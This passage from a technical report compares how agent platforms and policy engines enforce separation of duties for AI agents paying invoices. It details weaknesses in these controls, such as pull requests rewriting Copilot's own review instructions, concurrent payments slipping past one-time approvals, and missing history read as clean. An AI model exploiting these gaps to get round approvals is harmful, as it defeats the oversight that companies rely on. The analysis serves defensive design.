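The missing check is a small extension of ANSI's static constraint. Let perms(x) be the permissions of identity x, and let ps contain "create invoice" and "release payment". If a₁ to aₖ are the agents linked to person p, the check is:

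for every person p: |(perms(p) ∪ perms(a₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(aₖ)) ∩ ps| < 2

Each of Ana's agents holds one of the two conflicting permissions, so each passes when the software checks it alone. Ana fails if the check combines her agents' permissions, because together they hold both.

The formula is easy to calculate, but somebody has to decide which agents belong to which person. Microsoft Entra already records some of these relationships. An agent's owners manage its technical side, its sponsors are accountable for it, and its managers can request access packages for it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, so a company could itself export the sponsors and package assignments and add up the permissions of each sponsor's agents.

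A sponsor isn't necessarily the person who gives the agent instructions. If Carla sponsors the invoice agent and Dev sponsors the payment agent, adding up access by sponsor finds no conflict, even if Ana uses both. If Carla sponsors both but never uses them, the calculation flags her instead of Ana.

Sponsorship can also change without anyone requesting new access. When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers their agents to their manager. A manager who already sponsors the payment agent could inherit the invoice agent, so a company would have to repeat the calculation whenever a sponsor changes.

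Linking each agent to everyone who may instruct it would be more accurate, because someone who can tell an agent to create an invoice can, in effect, create one. But if the whole department uses the invoice agent, nobody in the department could use the payment agent, and a small office may not be able to manage that much separation.

The problem is easier when agents have no permissions of their own and use the user's instead. According to Okta's *Govern access to AI agents*, an agent linked to an application can act only on behalf of a user who is signed in to it. If the accounting system checks Ana's own permissions on every call, a static rule for Ana covers all her agents. Without permission to release payments, she can't pay invoice 4711 through any of them. This satisfies rule 4, but a static rule also stops her from paying Ben's invoices.

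Entra supports the same arrangement. Entra Diff reports that when an agent acts on behalf of a user, Conditional Access evaluates the user rather than the agent. But a payment agent that runs overnight has no signed-in user and needs its own permissions. If Ana can add invoice 4711 to the agent's queue, a static rule that checks only her permissions won't stop the payment.

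## Approval steps and whether they require a second person

Many agent platforms can make an agent wait for a person's approval before each payment. As with AWS's approval step, this separates duties only if the approver is someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

Workato's *User confirmation* distinguishes two kinds of approval. In the first, Workato's agents, which it calls genies, can pause before an action and show the user the values they are about to submit. This lets the user catch the model's mistakes, such as when the user has mentioned two ticket numbers and the genie picks the wrong one. The second kind, "business approvals", goes to a different person, such as a manager, and is the only one of the two that separates duties. A company can use both, so that Ana confirms the agent has the right invoice and Carla, a supervisor, decides whether to pay it.

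### What an approval has to record

A log entry that reads "payment approved" isn't enough to rule out self-approval. The product also needs to record:

- who asked for the action, meaning the person behind the agent
- who approved it, based on a login and not on what the agent reports
- which item they approved, with details such as the amount and the bank account
- whether anyone has already used the approval

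A check for self-approval compares the person who requested an action with the person who approves it, so it doesn't stop people from approving payment of invoices they created. Suppose Ben asks an agent to pay invoice 4711, and the approval request goes to Ana, who created the invoice. Ana didn't request the payment, so the check lets her release the money. To prevent this, the product also needs the name of the invoice's creator.

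Rule 3 needs a count as well. Let approvers(i, v) be the set of people who have approved version v of item i. A payment above $10,000 may go ahead only if:

|approvers(i, v) \ {creator(i)}| ≥ 2

Because approvers(i, v) is a set, two approvals from Carla count as one. A change to the amount creates a new version, which needs new approvals. The product must also cancel the approvals once the payment goes through, as AWS does with one-time approvals within a session.

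### Copilot's pull requests on GitHub

On GitHub, a developer usually changes a project's code by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before somebody merges it into the main version. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, also known as the Copilot coding agent, can write the code and open the pull request itself. A developer could then ask Copilot for a change and review it as if a colleague had written it.

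GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for a pull request doesn't count toward the required number. GitHub explains elsewhere that this person can still click "approve", but someone else must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, states the rule more strictly in *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, where the requester can't approve at all. Both versions have the same effect on merging. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* gives the rule's purpose as "an independent review before merge".

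The process works like this:

1. On Monday, Ana assigns a task to Copilot.
2. Copilot writes the code on a separate branch and opens a draft pull request. Each commit, or saved change, lists Ana as a co-author.
3. On Thursday, Ana approves the pull request. GitHub doesn't count her approval.
4. Ben approves it. If the repository requires one approval, the pull request now has it.

GitHub's check is based on the person who instructed the agent rather than the agent itself, but GitHub doesn't explain whether it identifies that person from the co-author's name or from a separate record of who assigned the task.

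GitHub enforces rule 2 for Copilot's pull requests if asking for the change counts as creating the item and approving it counts as releasing it. The delay from Monday to Thursday makes no difference. But if the repository doesn't require approvals, no second person has to take part.

The rule clearly bars Ana from approving the pull request she asked for, but GitHub's documentation doesn't address whether Ben can approve it after asking Copilot to change the code. Anyone with write access can request such changes by commenting on the pull request. If Ben does so and then approves the result, he has approved code that he asked for himself.

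For rule 3, GitHub announced that an administrator can require a set number of approvals from specified teams for particular files. A company could require one approval from each of two teams for any change to its payment software. If no one belongs to both teams, two different people must approve the change, as with the green and yellow teams at the banks.

### When Copilot is also the reviewer

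Copilot can also review code, which could again remove the second person from approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 1, 2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. If somebody adds new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

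A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the Copilot cloud agent. If both features work together, Ana could ask for a change, and Copilot could both write it and give the only required approval. GitHub's documentation doesn't make clear whether Copilot may approve its own agent's pull requests, so a company should test this before turning the setting on.

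A Copilot review has two other weaknesses as a control. According to GitHub, the reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch with the proposed changes. A pull request could therefore change the instructions for its own review. Copilot also skips some files, including those that list a project's software dependencies.

GitHub says administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. A company that wants two people involved in changes to its payment software should exclude that software's files from Copilot's approvals.

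### Initiators and approvers at DFNS

DFNS runs a custody platform through which companies hold and send digital assets, such as stablecoins. Its guide to automated approvals, last modified on October 26, 2026, calls the party that starts a transaction the maker and the party that approves it the checker:

1. The maker starts a transaction from a DFNS wallet.
2. The policy engine intercepts it and holds it as pending.
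3. Members of an approval group approve or reject it. The group can include people and service accounts, which are accounts for programs.
4. The transaction goes ahead once enough members have approved. In the guide's example, one is enough.

The "initiatorCanApprove" setting determines whether the maker may also approve. The example sets it to "true" so that one person can try out the whole process. DFNS tells customers to set it to "false" in production, because the maker could otherwise bypass the checker. If a company copies the example without changing this setting, one person can complete the approval step alone.

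DFNS also advises customers to use separate identities for the maker and checker. This is necessary but not sufficient, because one person can control two identities. If Ana's agent starts a payment from its own service account, the agent is the initiator, so Ana can approve the payment under her own name. GitHub's rule would prevent the equivalent approval because it excludes the person who instructed Copilot.

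The same problem can arise with approvals. In the DFNS example, a program checks each transaction's function, recipient and amount, and approves routine cases without a person. If Ana can edit that program, she can effectively approve her own payments. Sandhu's rule about programmers would bar whoever writes the program from also starting the payments.

DFNS therefore enforces rule 2 for its own transactions, but only between identities. To meet rule 3, a company would need to require two approvals and, if both approvers must be people, keep service accounts out of the group. DFNS lists approval quorums among its treasury policies, but the guide shows only a quorum of one.

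The example policy also covers only wallets with a particular tag. If Ana can send money from a wallet without the tag, the policy won't stop the payment.

### Approvals in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio has one approval feature that appears in the chat and another that can involve several people.

Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry from September 1, describes a setting that lets the person who builds an agent mark a tool as needing approval. The agent then pauses before each call to that tool. The approval request appears wherever people use the agent, such as in Microsoft Teams. In a private chat, that means the person who asks the agent to pay an invoice can also approve the payment. The entry doesn't mention sending the request to anyone else.

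Ana can also "approve for the session". The roadmap entry doesn't define which calls that approval covers. If it covers every later call to the payment tool, approving invoice 4711 this way would let the agent pay invoice 4712 without asking.

The second feature is more useful for separating duties. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a process in which each human stage has its own approvers. The builder names them in an "Assigned to" field and chooses whether the first response is enough or everyone must approve. Microsoft doesn't state whether the requester can be one of the approvers.

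The builder could enforce rule 2 with a condition. The flow would look up who created invoice 4711 in the accounting system and pass that name to the approval process. If Carla created the invoice, the condition would send the request to Dev instead. Microsoft documents conditions that route requests based on such inputs, but the customer has to supply the creator's name.

For rule 3, the builder could add two human stages with different approvers. Microsoft warns that assigning the same approver to more than one stage makes the flow fail. This looks more like a technical limitation than a security feature, but it helps keep the approvers distinct. The creator could still be one of them unless a condition prevents it.

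Some approval stages can use an AI model instead of a person. In Microsoft's example, an expense of up to $5,000 needs only the AI's approval, while a larger one also goes to a manager, then through another AI check, and then to the finance department. Microsoft recommends including human approval for sensitive cases such as financial transactions. The whole feature is in preview, and Microsoft says preview features aren't meant for production use.

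A human approver may also see the wrong requester. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* says that approval details always show the creator of the flow, to prevent people from faking the sender. Microsoft also says that "Requested by" in review requests from Copilot Studio's computer-use tool means the person who built the tool. If Dev built the payment flow and Ana made the request, Carla could see Dev's name on it. The builder can add Ana's name to the details, but has to get it from a reliable source.

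### Delegated approval in Creatio

Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes a choice between self-confirmation, where the user in the chat approves, and delegated approval, where the request goes to people with a particular role. With self-confirmation, a second person is involved only if the user doesn't answer within five minutes, in which case the request goes to a delegated approver.

Even with delegated approval, Creatio doesn't describe anything that excludes the requester from the approving role, so Ana may be able to approve her own request if she holds that role. New policies also start in "Observe" mode, which logs tool calls without blocking them. A company has to switch to "Enforce" before the approval step can stop a payment.

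### Auth0 and Okta

Auth0, an identity platform owned by Okta, can ask for approval on a person's phone while an agent works in the background. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes the process:

1. The agent's backend, the program that runs it, sends Auth0 a request naming a user. It can include details such as the payee and the amount.
2. Auth0 notifies that user, who approves or denies the request.
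3. After an approval, Auth0 gives the backend a token that lets the agent complete the action.

In many uses, the approver is the person the agent works for. For example, someone whose agent has found a flight may want to approve the purchase. Self-approval is the purpose in such cases, so Auth0 has no reason to block it.

The backend can also name someone other than the requester as the approver. Auth0 (2025) demonstrates this in a tutorial about a fictional zoo, where any employee can report an emergency but a coordinator must approve the emergency protocol. The tutorial calls for "double validation", but its code sends every request to one coordinator, whose user ID the developer stores in a configuration file. The code doesn't check whether the coordinator also made the report, so that coordinator can report an emergency and then approve the protocol.

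The tutorial's code also sends the same message for every emergency, so the approval isn't tied to a particular report. A payment system should include the invoice number, supplier and amount in each request.

The token belongs to the coordinator, so the zoo's system receives the coordinator's identity instead of the employee's. In accounts payable, the accounting system might record that Carla paid invoice 4711 but not that Ana requested the payment. The company would have to keep Ana's name in another record.

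A developer could implement rule 2 by looking up the invoice's creator and sending the request to somebody else. For rule 3, the backend would send requests to two different people and wait for both approvals. It would also have to stop anyone from using the resulting tokens for a second payment.

Okta blocks requesters from approving some of their own access requests, and says it does this for separation of duties. If the reviewers are a group's members or owners, the requester can't approve, even when nobody else is in the group. But these approvals, like Entra's, grant access to an application and don't cover individual payments.

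Okta (2026) announced a research release of its Agent Gateway in July. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway checks both the agent and the user behind it, and logs their identities with the outcome. These logs could help an auditor trace one user's actions across two agents. The announcement doesn't describe an approval by a second person.

The grades below apply to the items that each product handles, so GitHub's apply to pull requests and DFNS's to its own transactions.

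| Product | Self-approval | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot's pull requests | Doesn't count | Enforced by a documented feature | Enforced by a documented feature, with two separate teams |
| DFNS | Blocked if the customer sets "initiatorCanApprove" to false | Enforced by a documented feature, but only between identities | Quorum setting exists; two approvers not demonstrated |
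| Copilot Studio, approval in the chat | Not addressed | No support found | No support found |
| Copilot Studio, multistage approval | Not addressed | Possible if the customer supplies the history | Possible if the customer supplies the history |
| Creatio | Allowed in self-confirmation; not addressed in delegated approval | No support found | No support found |
| Auth0 | Allowed; the developer chooses the approver | Possible if the customer supplies the history | Possible if the customer supplies the history |
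| Okta access requests | Blocked for group reviewers | No support found | No support found |
| Okta Agent Gateway | No approval step described | No support found | No support found |

### Keeping the history in the system that owns the item

GitHub and DFNS do better because they keep the items they protect in their own systems. GitHub holds a pull request in one place from the first commit to the merge and stores the approvals with it, which is close to Sandhu's check voucher. Ana can log out, change devices and come back on Thursday without losing that history. GitHub can also count both approvals if Carla and Dev approve in separate sessions.

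A gateway has to rebuild this history from the tool calls that pass through it, as the interceptors and database for AgentCore would. If somebody changes the invoice in a browser after Carla approves it, the gateway may not record the change. GitHub can dismiss an approval after a change because it stores both the code and the approval.

GitHub also runs the agent, so it can identify who assigned the task. An accounting system called by another company's agent receives only the information in the call, so a shared login can still make its history useless for identifying that person.

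Each of these systems checks only its own items for self-approval. Suppose Ana creates an invoice in the accounting system, Ben starts the payment through DFNS, and Ana approves the payment. DFNS's self-approval check passes because Ben started the payment, even though Ana has released the money for an invoice she created.

DFNS's approval program can query other systems, so a company could have it look up the invoice's creator before approving a payment. But if the quorum is one, Ana could approve the payment before the program responds. To prevent this, the company would have to keep her out of the approval group or make the program's approval mandatory.

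The Texas conflict between changing bank details and entering a payment is harder still, because no single item connects the two steps. Even if each system requires a second person to approve its own step, neither would detect that Ana had started both.

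## Evidence from open-source code, specifications and tests

Most of the evidence so far is product documentation. Public code is better evidence because anyone can run it on Ana's payment and see whether it blocks the payment. AWS has published Dogwood, the language behind AgentCore's temporal policies, and Microsoft has published a specification and a toolkit for controlling agents. All three can express at least part of the test rules, but none comes with a ready-made record of who created invoice 4711.

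### How Dogwood passes history to Cedar

Cedar decides from the current request alone, so Dogwood has to put the past into the request. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context. The interpreter, the program that runs Dogwood policies, fills in that field from the event history before Cedar makes the decision. For rule 2, this would work as follows:

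1. The company writes a forbid policy for payments, with a temporal condition that looks for the same person creating the same invoice.
2. The interpreter replaces the condition with a context field.
3. When Ana asks to pay invoice 4711, the interpreter searches the history, finds that she created it, and sets the field to true.
4. Cedar evaluates what is now an ordinary policy and denies the payment.

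With an invented field name, Cedar's part looks roughly like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource
)
when { context.callerCreatedInvoice };
```

OASIS's XACML profile has the same structure, with a stateless engine and another component that supplies the history. An AgentCore interceptor that fills in "created_by" does much the same job. Dogwood's advantage is that the search is part of the policy, where an auditor can read it, rather than in a separate program.

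Dogwood's operators come from a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to earlier events, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. "First-order" means that it can compare values, such as invoice numbers, between events. In the usual notation for this logic, rule 2 is:

release(p, i) → ¬ ◆[0, w] create(p, i)

Under the formula, if p releases the payment for invoice i, p must not have created i within the past period w. This is correct only if p is a person. According to InfoQ, a Dogwood event contains the requesting principal. If Ana's agents call the tools under their own identities, p is therefore an agent, and the formula does not enforce rule 4.

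### Counting different approvers

The open language has an operator, "count_distinct_within", that AWS doesn't list for the hosted service. It counts the different values a field has had within a time window. Rule 3 needs this because the ordinary count would accept two approvals from the same supervisor.

It doesn't solve the whole problem. In the table, Ana created invoice 4711, and the policy counts only approvals of that invoice.

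| Recorded approvals | Ordinary count | Distinct count | Does this satisfy rule 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, then Carla again | 2 | 1 | No |
| Carla, then Dev | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Carla, then Ana | 2 | 2 | No, because Ana is the creator |
| Carla, from two accounts | 2 | 2 | No, because Carla is one person |

The third case needs another policy that forbids people from approving invoices they created. If the payment policy then counts only completed approvals, it will not count Ana's. The fourth case is an identity problem, which the company has to solve before the events reach Dogwood.

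It is unclear whether AgentCore accepts the operator. AWS lists only "count" and "sum" as aggregations in the hosted service, but refers customers to the Dogwood language guide for the complete syntax. A customer could find out by trying to create a policy that uses it.

If AgentCore accepts the operator, it would be useful there even though a session contains only one principal's calls. The RequestApproval tool described earlier returns the approvers' names as outputs in Ben's session, so one policy could require two different names, however many supervisors the company has.

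### The loss of automated analysis

Cedar's supporters value it partly because software can check its policies without running them, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit for doing this. The toolkit can't analyze temporal conditions, so a policy set that uses them can no longer be formally analyzed as a whole. InfoQ reports that AWS gives this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

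Suppose a company has one policy that permits a payment if an approval came within the past hour, and another, written by mistake, that forbids a payment if an approval came within the past 24 hours. Any approval from the past hour also falls within the past 24 hours, so the first policy can never let a payment through.

Cedar's tools can find a forbid policy that cancels out a permit policy. But Dogwood turns the two conditions into separate context fields, and nothing in Cedar links them. A tool that checked only the fields would include a case where the one-hour field is true and the 24-hour field is false, which no real history could produce, so it would report that the permit sometimes takes effect.

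This mistake blocks payments, so somebody would notice it quickly. A mistake that allows too much, such as a permit that lets payments bypass an approval, could go unnoticed for months. The company can still analyze its plain Cedar policies separately, but it has to find errors in the temporal ones by reading and testing them.

AgentCore validates temporal policies when a customer creates them. In AWS's example, the command is set to reject the policy if validation produces any finding. Customers can also describe a temporal policy in ordinary language and have the service write the Dogwood. Someone should read the result closely, because a policy that matches the wrong kind of event can be valid and still fail to separate duties.

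NVIDIA faces a similar choice with OpenShell, its open-source project for running agents in a sandbox. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives "decidable policy comparison" as one reason for adopting Cedar, meaning that software can always determine whether one policy allows more than another. OpenShell's roadmap includes temporal policies, and NVIDIA will have to decide how much of this ability to compare policies it will give up to support them.

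AWS's Greenlight may recover some of what Dogwood loses. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS, says Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. He adds that some checks are inconclusive, and that a permission check covers only the runtime and gateway the customer names. The agent might still reach the accounting system through another gateway. Pogorelec reports that teams can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. That would help a company test a payment rule on last month's invoices. It isn't clear whether any of this applies to policies that customers write themselves in Dogwood.

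### Three transfers at the same time

An AWS example shows a mistake that is easy to make in any rule about past events. A company limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 in total. The agent requests three transfers of $2,000, and all three requests arrive before any transfer finishes.

InfoQ describes two versions of the policy. One adds up responses (completed transfers), and the other adds up requests, including the current one.

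| Request | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The first policy lets the agent transfer $6,000. The second stops it at $4,000. They differ by a single word.

A policy that counts requests also counts transfers that fail. If the bank rejects the first two, the agent has moved no money, but the policy still blocks the third until the earlier requests fall outside the time window. For a spending limit, blocking too many transfers is better than allowing too many.

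Separation rules can't always use the safer word. Rule 2 needs the invoice number, which appears only in the response. A policy could match the request to create the invoice if it used the supplier's own invoice number, which is on the bill before Ana enters the bill. Both tools would have to take that number as an input, and the payment tool would have to verify that it belongs to invoice 4711. Otherwise, the agent could give the number of another bill.

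AWS's one-time approval for the hosted service appears to have the same weakness. Its condition is that no transfer has *finished* since the approval:

1. A supervisor approves one payment.
2. The agent requests a payment. No payment has finished since the approval, so the engine allows it.
3. While the accounting system is still processing it, the agent requests a second payment. There is still no finished payment, so the engine allows that too.

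This follows from the documented rules, not from a laboratory test. AgentCore handles only one authorization request at a time in each session, but the engine can finish authorizing the first payment well before that payment completes.

Replacing "response" with "request" in that condition would block every payment, as in the one-minute pause example. It is safer to have the payment tool mark the approval as used before it sends any money.

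### What the open language leaves to its operator

AWS warns that Dogwood's reference interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for authorizing real actions. InfoQ summarizes what the repository expects from an operator, which amounts to building a trustworthy event log. Each requirement matters for invoice 4711:

- The operator must be able to trust the timestamps. If somebody can backdate the invoice's creation, it may fall outside the policy's time window.
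- The operator must authenticate events. Otherwise, a forged event could show that Ben created Ana's invoice or that Dev approved it.
- Names must stay consistent. Dogwood generates one action for each tool in the MCP server's list, so if a supplier renames "create invoice" to "add invoice", a policy that searches for the old name finds nothing and lets Ana pay.
- Storage must be durable, and one customer's history must never reach another customer.
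- The operator needs a policy on how long to keep the log. Tool calls contain sensitive data, which is a reason to delete them early, but rule 2 needs them until somebody pays the invoice.

The log also has to record more than the method and tool names. The July 2026 version of MCP requires headers that contain these names, so ordinary web infrastructure can identify which tool an agent is calling. A log built only from those headers would show that Ana created an invoice but not which one.

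Developers can add their own event types to Dogwood. A company could use this to record invoices that people enter in a browser, if the accounting system reports them. The hosted service records only the traffic that passes through its gateway.

| Feature | Open Dogwood | Hosted temporal policies | Test rule affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting different values | Yes | Not listed | Rule 3 |
| Who records the events | The operator | AWS | All except rule 1 |
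| Whose actions one history contains | Depends on the operator's log | One principal, in one session | Rules 3 and 4 |
| How far back a rule can look | Depends on the operator's log | 24 hours | Rule 2 |
| Cedar's analysis of temporal conditions | No | No | All except rule 1 |
| Ready for production | Not with the reference interpreter | Yes | All |

The open language therefore suits separation of duties better than the service built on it, but only for a company willing to build the missing parts. InfoQ's account mentions no limit to one session or one principal in the language itself. With a shared, long-lived log, a Dogwood policy could stop Ana on Thursday and count approvals from Carla and Dev. The language's grade for rules 2, 3 and 4 is "possible if the customer supplies the history".

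AWS plans to add calendar-based time windows to the language, along with policies for handoffs and locks between agents. It also plans "liveness" rules about what must eventually happen, such as every invoice being paid. Schneider showed that a monitor that works by blocking actions can't enforce such rules, so they could only help a company notice a late payment.

### The Dogwood Local Engine

AWS has since introduced the Dogwood Local Engine on its open-source blog. Going by the name, customers probably run this engine themselves, which would fill the gap between the reference interpreter and the hosted service. In its summary, AWS says the language can refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes, but doesn't specify where the engine runs, what it stores, or whether one history can cover several principals.

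The engine's usefulness for separation of duties depends on those details. If each copy keeps its history in memory beside one agent, the record of invoice 4711 could disappear when that agent restarts, and a second agent would never have it. If each copy keeps a file on its own machine, the record would survive until Thursday, but Carla's and Dev's approvals might be in different files. Only a store shared by all the agents would support rules 3 and 4. A company considering the engine should first find out where it keeps its history. The summary alone doesn't justify a better grade than the language already has.

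### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) is meant to spare companies that build agents with several frameworks from rewriting the same rules for each one. It defines a common file that states where to check an agent, what information to give the policy engine, and what to do with the engine's decision. Microsoft publishes ACS with working code, and its example file has the version number 0.3.1-beta.

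A check can happen at eight points in an agent's run, including before and after each tool call. The policy returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host, the program running the agent, applies it.

Each check stands on its own. If a policy needs to know about earlier tool calls or approvals, the host has to include them in a "snapshot" that it sends with the request. For Ana's payment, the input might look like this. The outer structure is Microsoft's, simplified, and the contents of the snapshot are invented:

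```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "invoiceId": "4711", "amount": 18000 }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "actor": "ana",
    "prior_tool_calls": [
      { "tool": "create_invoice", "actor": "ana",
        "invoiceId": "4711" }
    ]
  },
  "tool": { "name": "release_payment" }
}
```

A rule that compares the two actors would deny this payment. But if the host keeps only the current conversation, the list of earlier calls is empty on Thursday, and the same rule allows the payment. ACS has safeguards for when the policy or evidence collection fails, but an empty list doesn't count as a failure, because a host with complete records also sends one when Ana has done nothing yet. To be safe, the policy has to deny payment of any invoice whose creator is missing.

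ACS can use a better source than the snapshot. Before the policy runs, ACS can collect evidence from outside services and add it to the input. A company could use this to look up in the accounting system who created invoice 4711. This resembles the CheckInvoice tool for AgentCore, but it doesn't rely on the agent to call it. The check still depends on the accounting system having the right creator on record and on the snapshot correctly identifying Ana as the person asking.

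Enforcement also depends on the host, which a company can control by running it on its own servers. If Ana runs it on her laptop, she could change the snapshot or ignore a denial, so the accounting system shouldn't accept payments from hosts that the company doesn't control. ACS gets the grade "possible if the customer supplies the history" for rules 2, 3 and 4.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

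ACS is a module of the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for policies, identities, sandboxing and logs. The toolkit's next version will adopt ACS as its policy language. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes version 3.0.0, a public preview with nine packages.

Agent OS, the package that intercepts tool calls, is "stateless by design". Each request includes its own context, so a company can run many copies without shared storage. The policy check on Ana's payment could therefore use her earlier actions only if the calling program included them in the request.

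The post's example comes close to rule 3. It requires at least two approvals within 30 minutes before an agent may delete records or write to production systems. A company could apply the same setting to payments. But mosiddi doesn't explain whether two approvals from one supervisor count as two, or whether the person who gave the agent its task may approve. The example identifies the agent as "analyst-1" but doesn't identify any person, so nothing in it could exclude Ana. The example also limits the agent to 100 calls a minute, which requires keeping a count between calls, but mosiddi doesn't say where that count or the approvals are stored.

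Several other features control how much power an agent has, which is a different matter from separating its powers:

- An agent that delegates work can pass on some of its permissions but never more than it has. An agent that can create and pay invoices could give the first permission to one helper and the second to another. Both helpers would have narrower access than their parent, which would still control the whole process.
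- Agents gain access as their trust score rises. In the default setup, a score of at least 900 out of 1,000 gives an agent full access, including the ability to modify policies. An agent that can pay invoices and rewrite the payment rules has the kind of power that Sandhu's rule about programmers was meant to prevent. Companies can change these levels, and for payments they should.
- The toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. An agent that makes 200 calls, one of which is a forbidden payment, has a rate of 0.5% and stays below the limit.

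Each agent identity names a human sponsor but, as with Entra's sponsors, that doesn't settle rule 4.

mosiddi's post shows no rule for separation of duties. The toolkit comes with sample policies, which users must review and adapt before production, and it accepts rules in Cedar and in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA). A company could write rule 2 in either, as long as the context contains the creator's name. For rules 2, 3 and 4, the grade is again "possible if the customer supplies the history".

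### OPA, Cerbos and OpenFGA

Companies can also use a general-purpose policy engine directly. Microsoft describes OPA and Cedar as mature and predictable, but says they don't define when to check an agent or what state to collect. OPA and Cerbos, another open-source engine, decide from the facts in the request and any data the operator has loaded, so the caller has to look up who created invoice 4711. OpenFGA stores relationships between people and items, so a company can record that Ana created invoice 4711 and let every payer except the creator release its payment. That rule would work on later days and from any session. However, another program has to record the relationship when Ana creates the invoice, using her name and not her agent's. OPA, Cerbos and OpenFGA all leave the company to make sure that every payment goes through the check.

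### What the published tests cover

Microsoft tests ACS for consistency by giving the same snapshots to different versions of the software and checking that the verdicts match. According to Microsoft, the .NET and Rust versions must return identical verdicts. These tests are useful for a company that moves an agent from one framework to another. They can't reveal an incomplete snapshot, because every version would return the same wrong verdict if the record of Monday's invoice were missing.

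The Agent Governance Toolkit includes nine templates for deliberately causing faults, such as tool timeouts, corrupted memory and simultaneous access. Simultaneous access is relevant to AWS's example of the three transfers. mosiddi presents the templates as tools for customers and reports no results from using them.

Microsoft has also compared agents whose rules are only in the prompt, which had a violation rate of 26.67%, with agents under the toolkit, which had a rate of 0%. The architecture post gives neither these figures nor a test design. Even at face value, the comparison supports only the modest point that blocking a call works better than asking a model not to make it. A policy engine should prevent nearly all violations of any rule for which it has the necessary facts, but Rule 2 is difficult because the engine may lack those facts.

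None of these tests covers separation of duties across sessions. Neither InfoQ's account of Dogwood nor Microsoft's two posts describe a case in which someone creates an item in one session and tries to release it in another. AWS's example of the three transfers is a step-by-step illustration of one spending limit, not a measurement of how a deployed system behaves.

A company could write such a test itself in an afternoon or so. These cases would cover rules 2, 3 and 4 for invoice 4711, which Ana created on Monday:

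| Replay | Correct decision | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays on Thursday, in a new session | Deny | The history ends with the session |
| Ben pays on Thursday, with two valid approvals | Allow | The rule blocks legitimate payers |
| Ana pays through a second agent | Deny | The checker compares agents, not people |
| Ana's agent pays immediately after creating the invoice | Deny | The record arrives too late |
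| Carla approves twice, then Ben pays | Deny | The rule counts approvals, not approvers |
| Ana and Carla approve, then Ben pays | Deny | The creator counts as an approver |
| Ben pays while the history is unavailable | Deny | The checker treats a missing record as a clean one |

The first, third and fourth replays should also include two valid approvals. Without them, rule 3 would block the payment even if rule 2, the separation rule, had failed.

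AWS offers Dogwood's reference interpreter for testing, so it is suitable for a first run. But the tester writes the history that the interpreter reads, so a pass shows only that the policy is correct. The company has to repeat the replays through its own gateway, with real logins and a test account at the bank, to find out whether the real log contains Monday's invoice under Ana's name.

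## Vendor announcements and what stands behind them

A company can replay invoice 4711 only through a product it already has. Before that, it may have little to judge the product by except the vendor's announcement, and vendors use "separation of duties" for at least four different controls.

### Four uses of the term

PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for MCP tool calls, applies the term separation of duties to how customers run the gateway. It says a security or compliance team can write policy "without ever holding the upstream credentials or grant tokens", so the people who write the rules can't use the gateway's password for the accounting system. This is useful and resembles Sandhu's rule about who may modify the programs. But it only separates duties among the people who run the gateway, and Ana is just a user, so it enforces none of the four test rules.

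In identity governance, "separation of duties" usually means that the software flags or blocks incompatible permissions. Okta's new rules on group membership are an example, and they address rule 1.

A third use involves human approval. hoop.dev, another gateway vendor, lists four functions that need separate identities: sending a prompt, approving a risky request, reading the model's response and auditing the session. It warns that a thief with a stolen token that could perform all four would be able to skip the review and erase the evidence. Requiring another identity to approve Ana's payment would cover part of rule 3, with the same gaps as DFNS's check.

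Some gateways also let past actions limit later ones. NHIMG's guide to agent gateways calls session-aware authorization "the real differentiator" because a policy that works for one request can fail when the next call depends on the previous step. AWS's temporal policies take earlier actions into account, but they address rule 2 only within a session.

### Saviynt's gateway in March and June

Saviynt launched its product for AI agents in March 2026. RegTech Analyst's *Saviynt unveils identity security for AI agents* quotes the chief executive, Sachin Nayyar, who said the company had "introduced real-time access enforcement and access gateway". *Announcing Saviynt Identity Security for AI*, by two other Saviynt executives (Goyal and Sinha, 2026), says the gateway inspects the steps an agent plans to take and weighs the risk. The gateway then allows an action, blocks it, limits its scope or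 sends it to a person for approval.

In June, the same two executives seemed to promise less. In *Delivering Intelligence to the AI Identity Control Plane*, Sinha and Goyal (2026) listed a "foundation for runtime authorization" among the gateway's new features and described real-time authorization as a future capability. But in a press release the same day, Saviynt (2026) said the gateway could already evaluate agents' actions in real time and block them.

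| Date | Source | Saviynt's description of the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Launch post | Judges each action in real time |
| June 15 | Product post | Checks an agent's purpose at registration; prepares for future real-time authorization |
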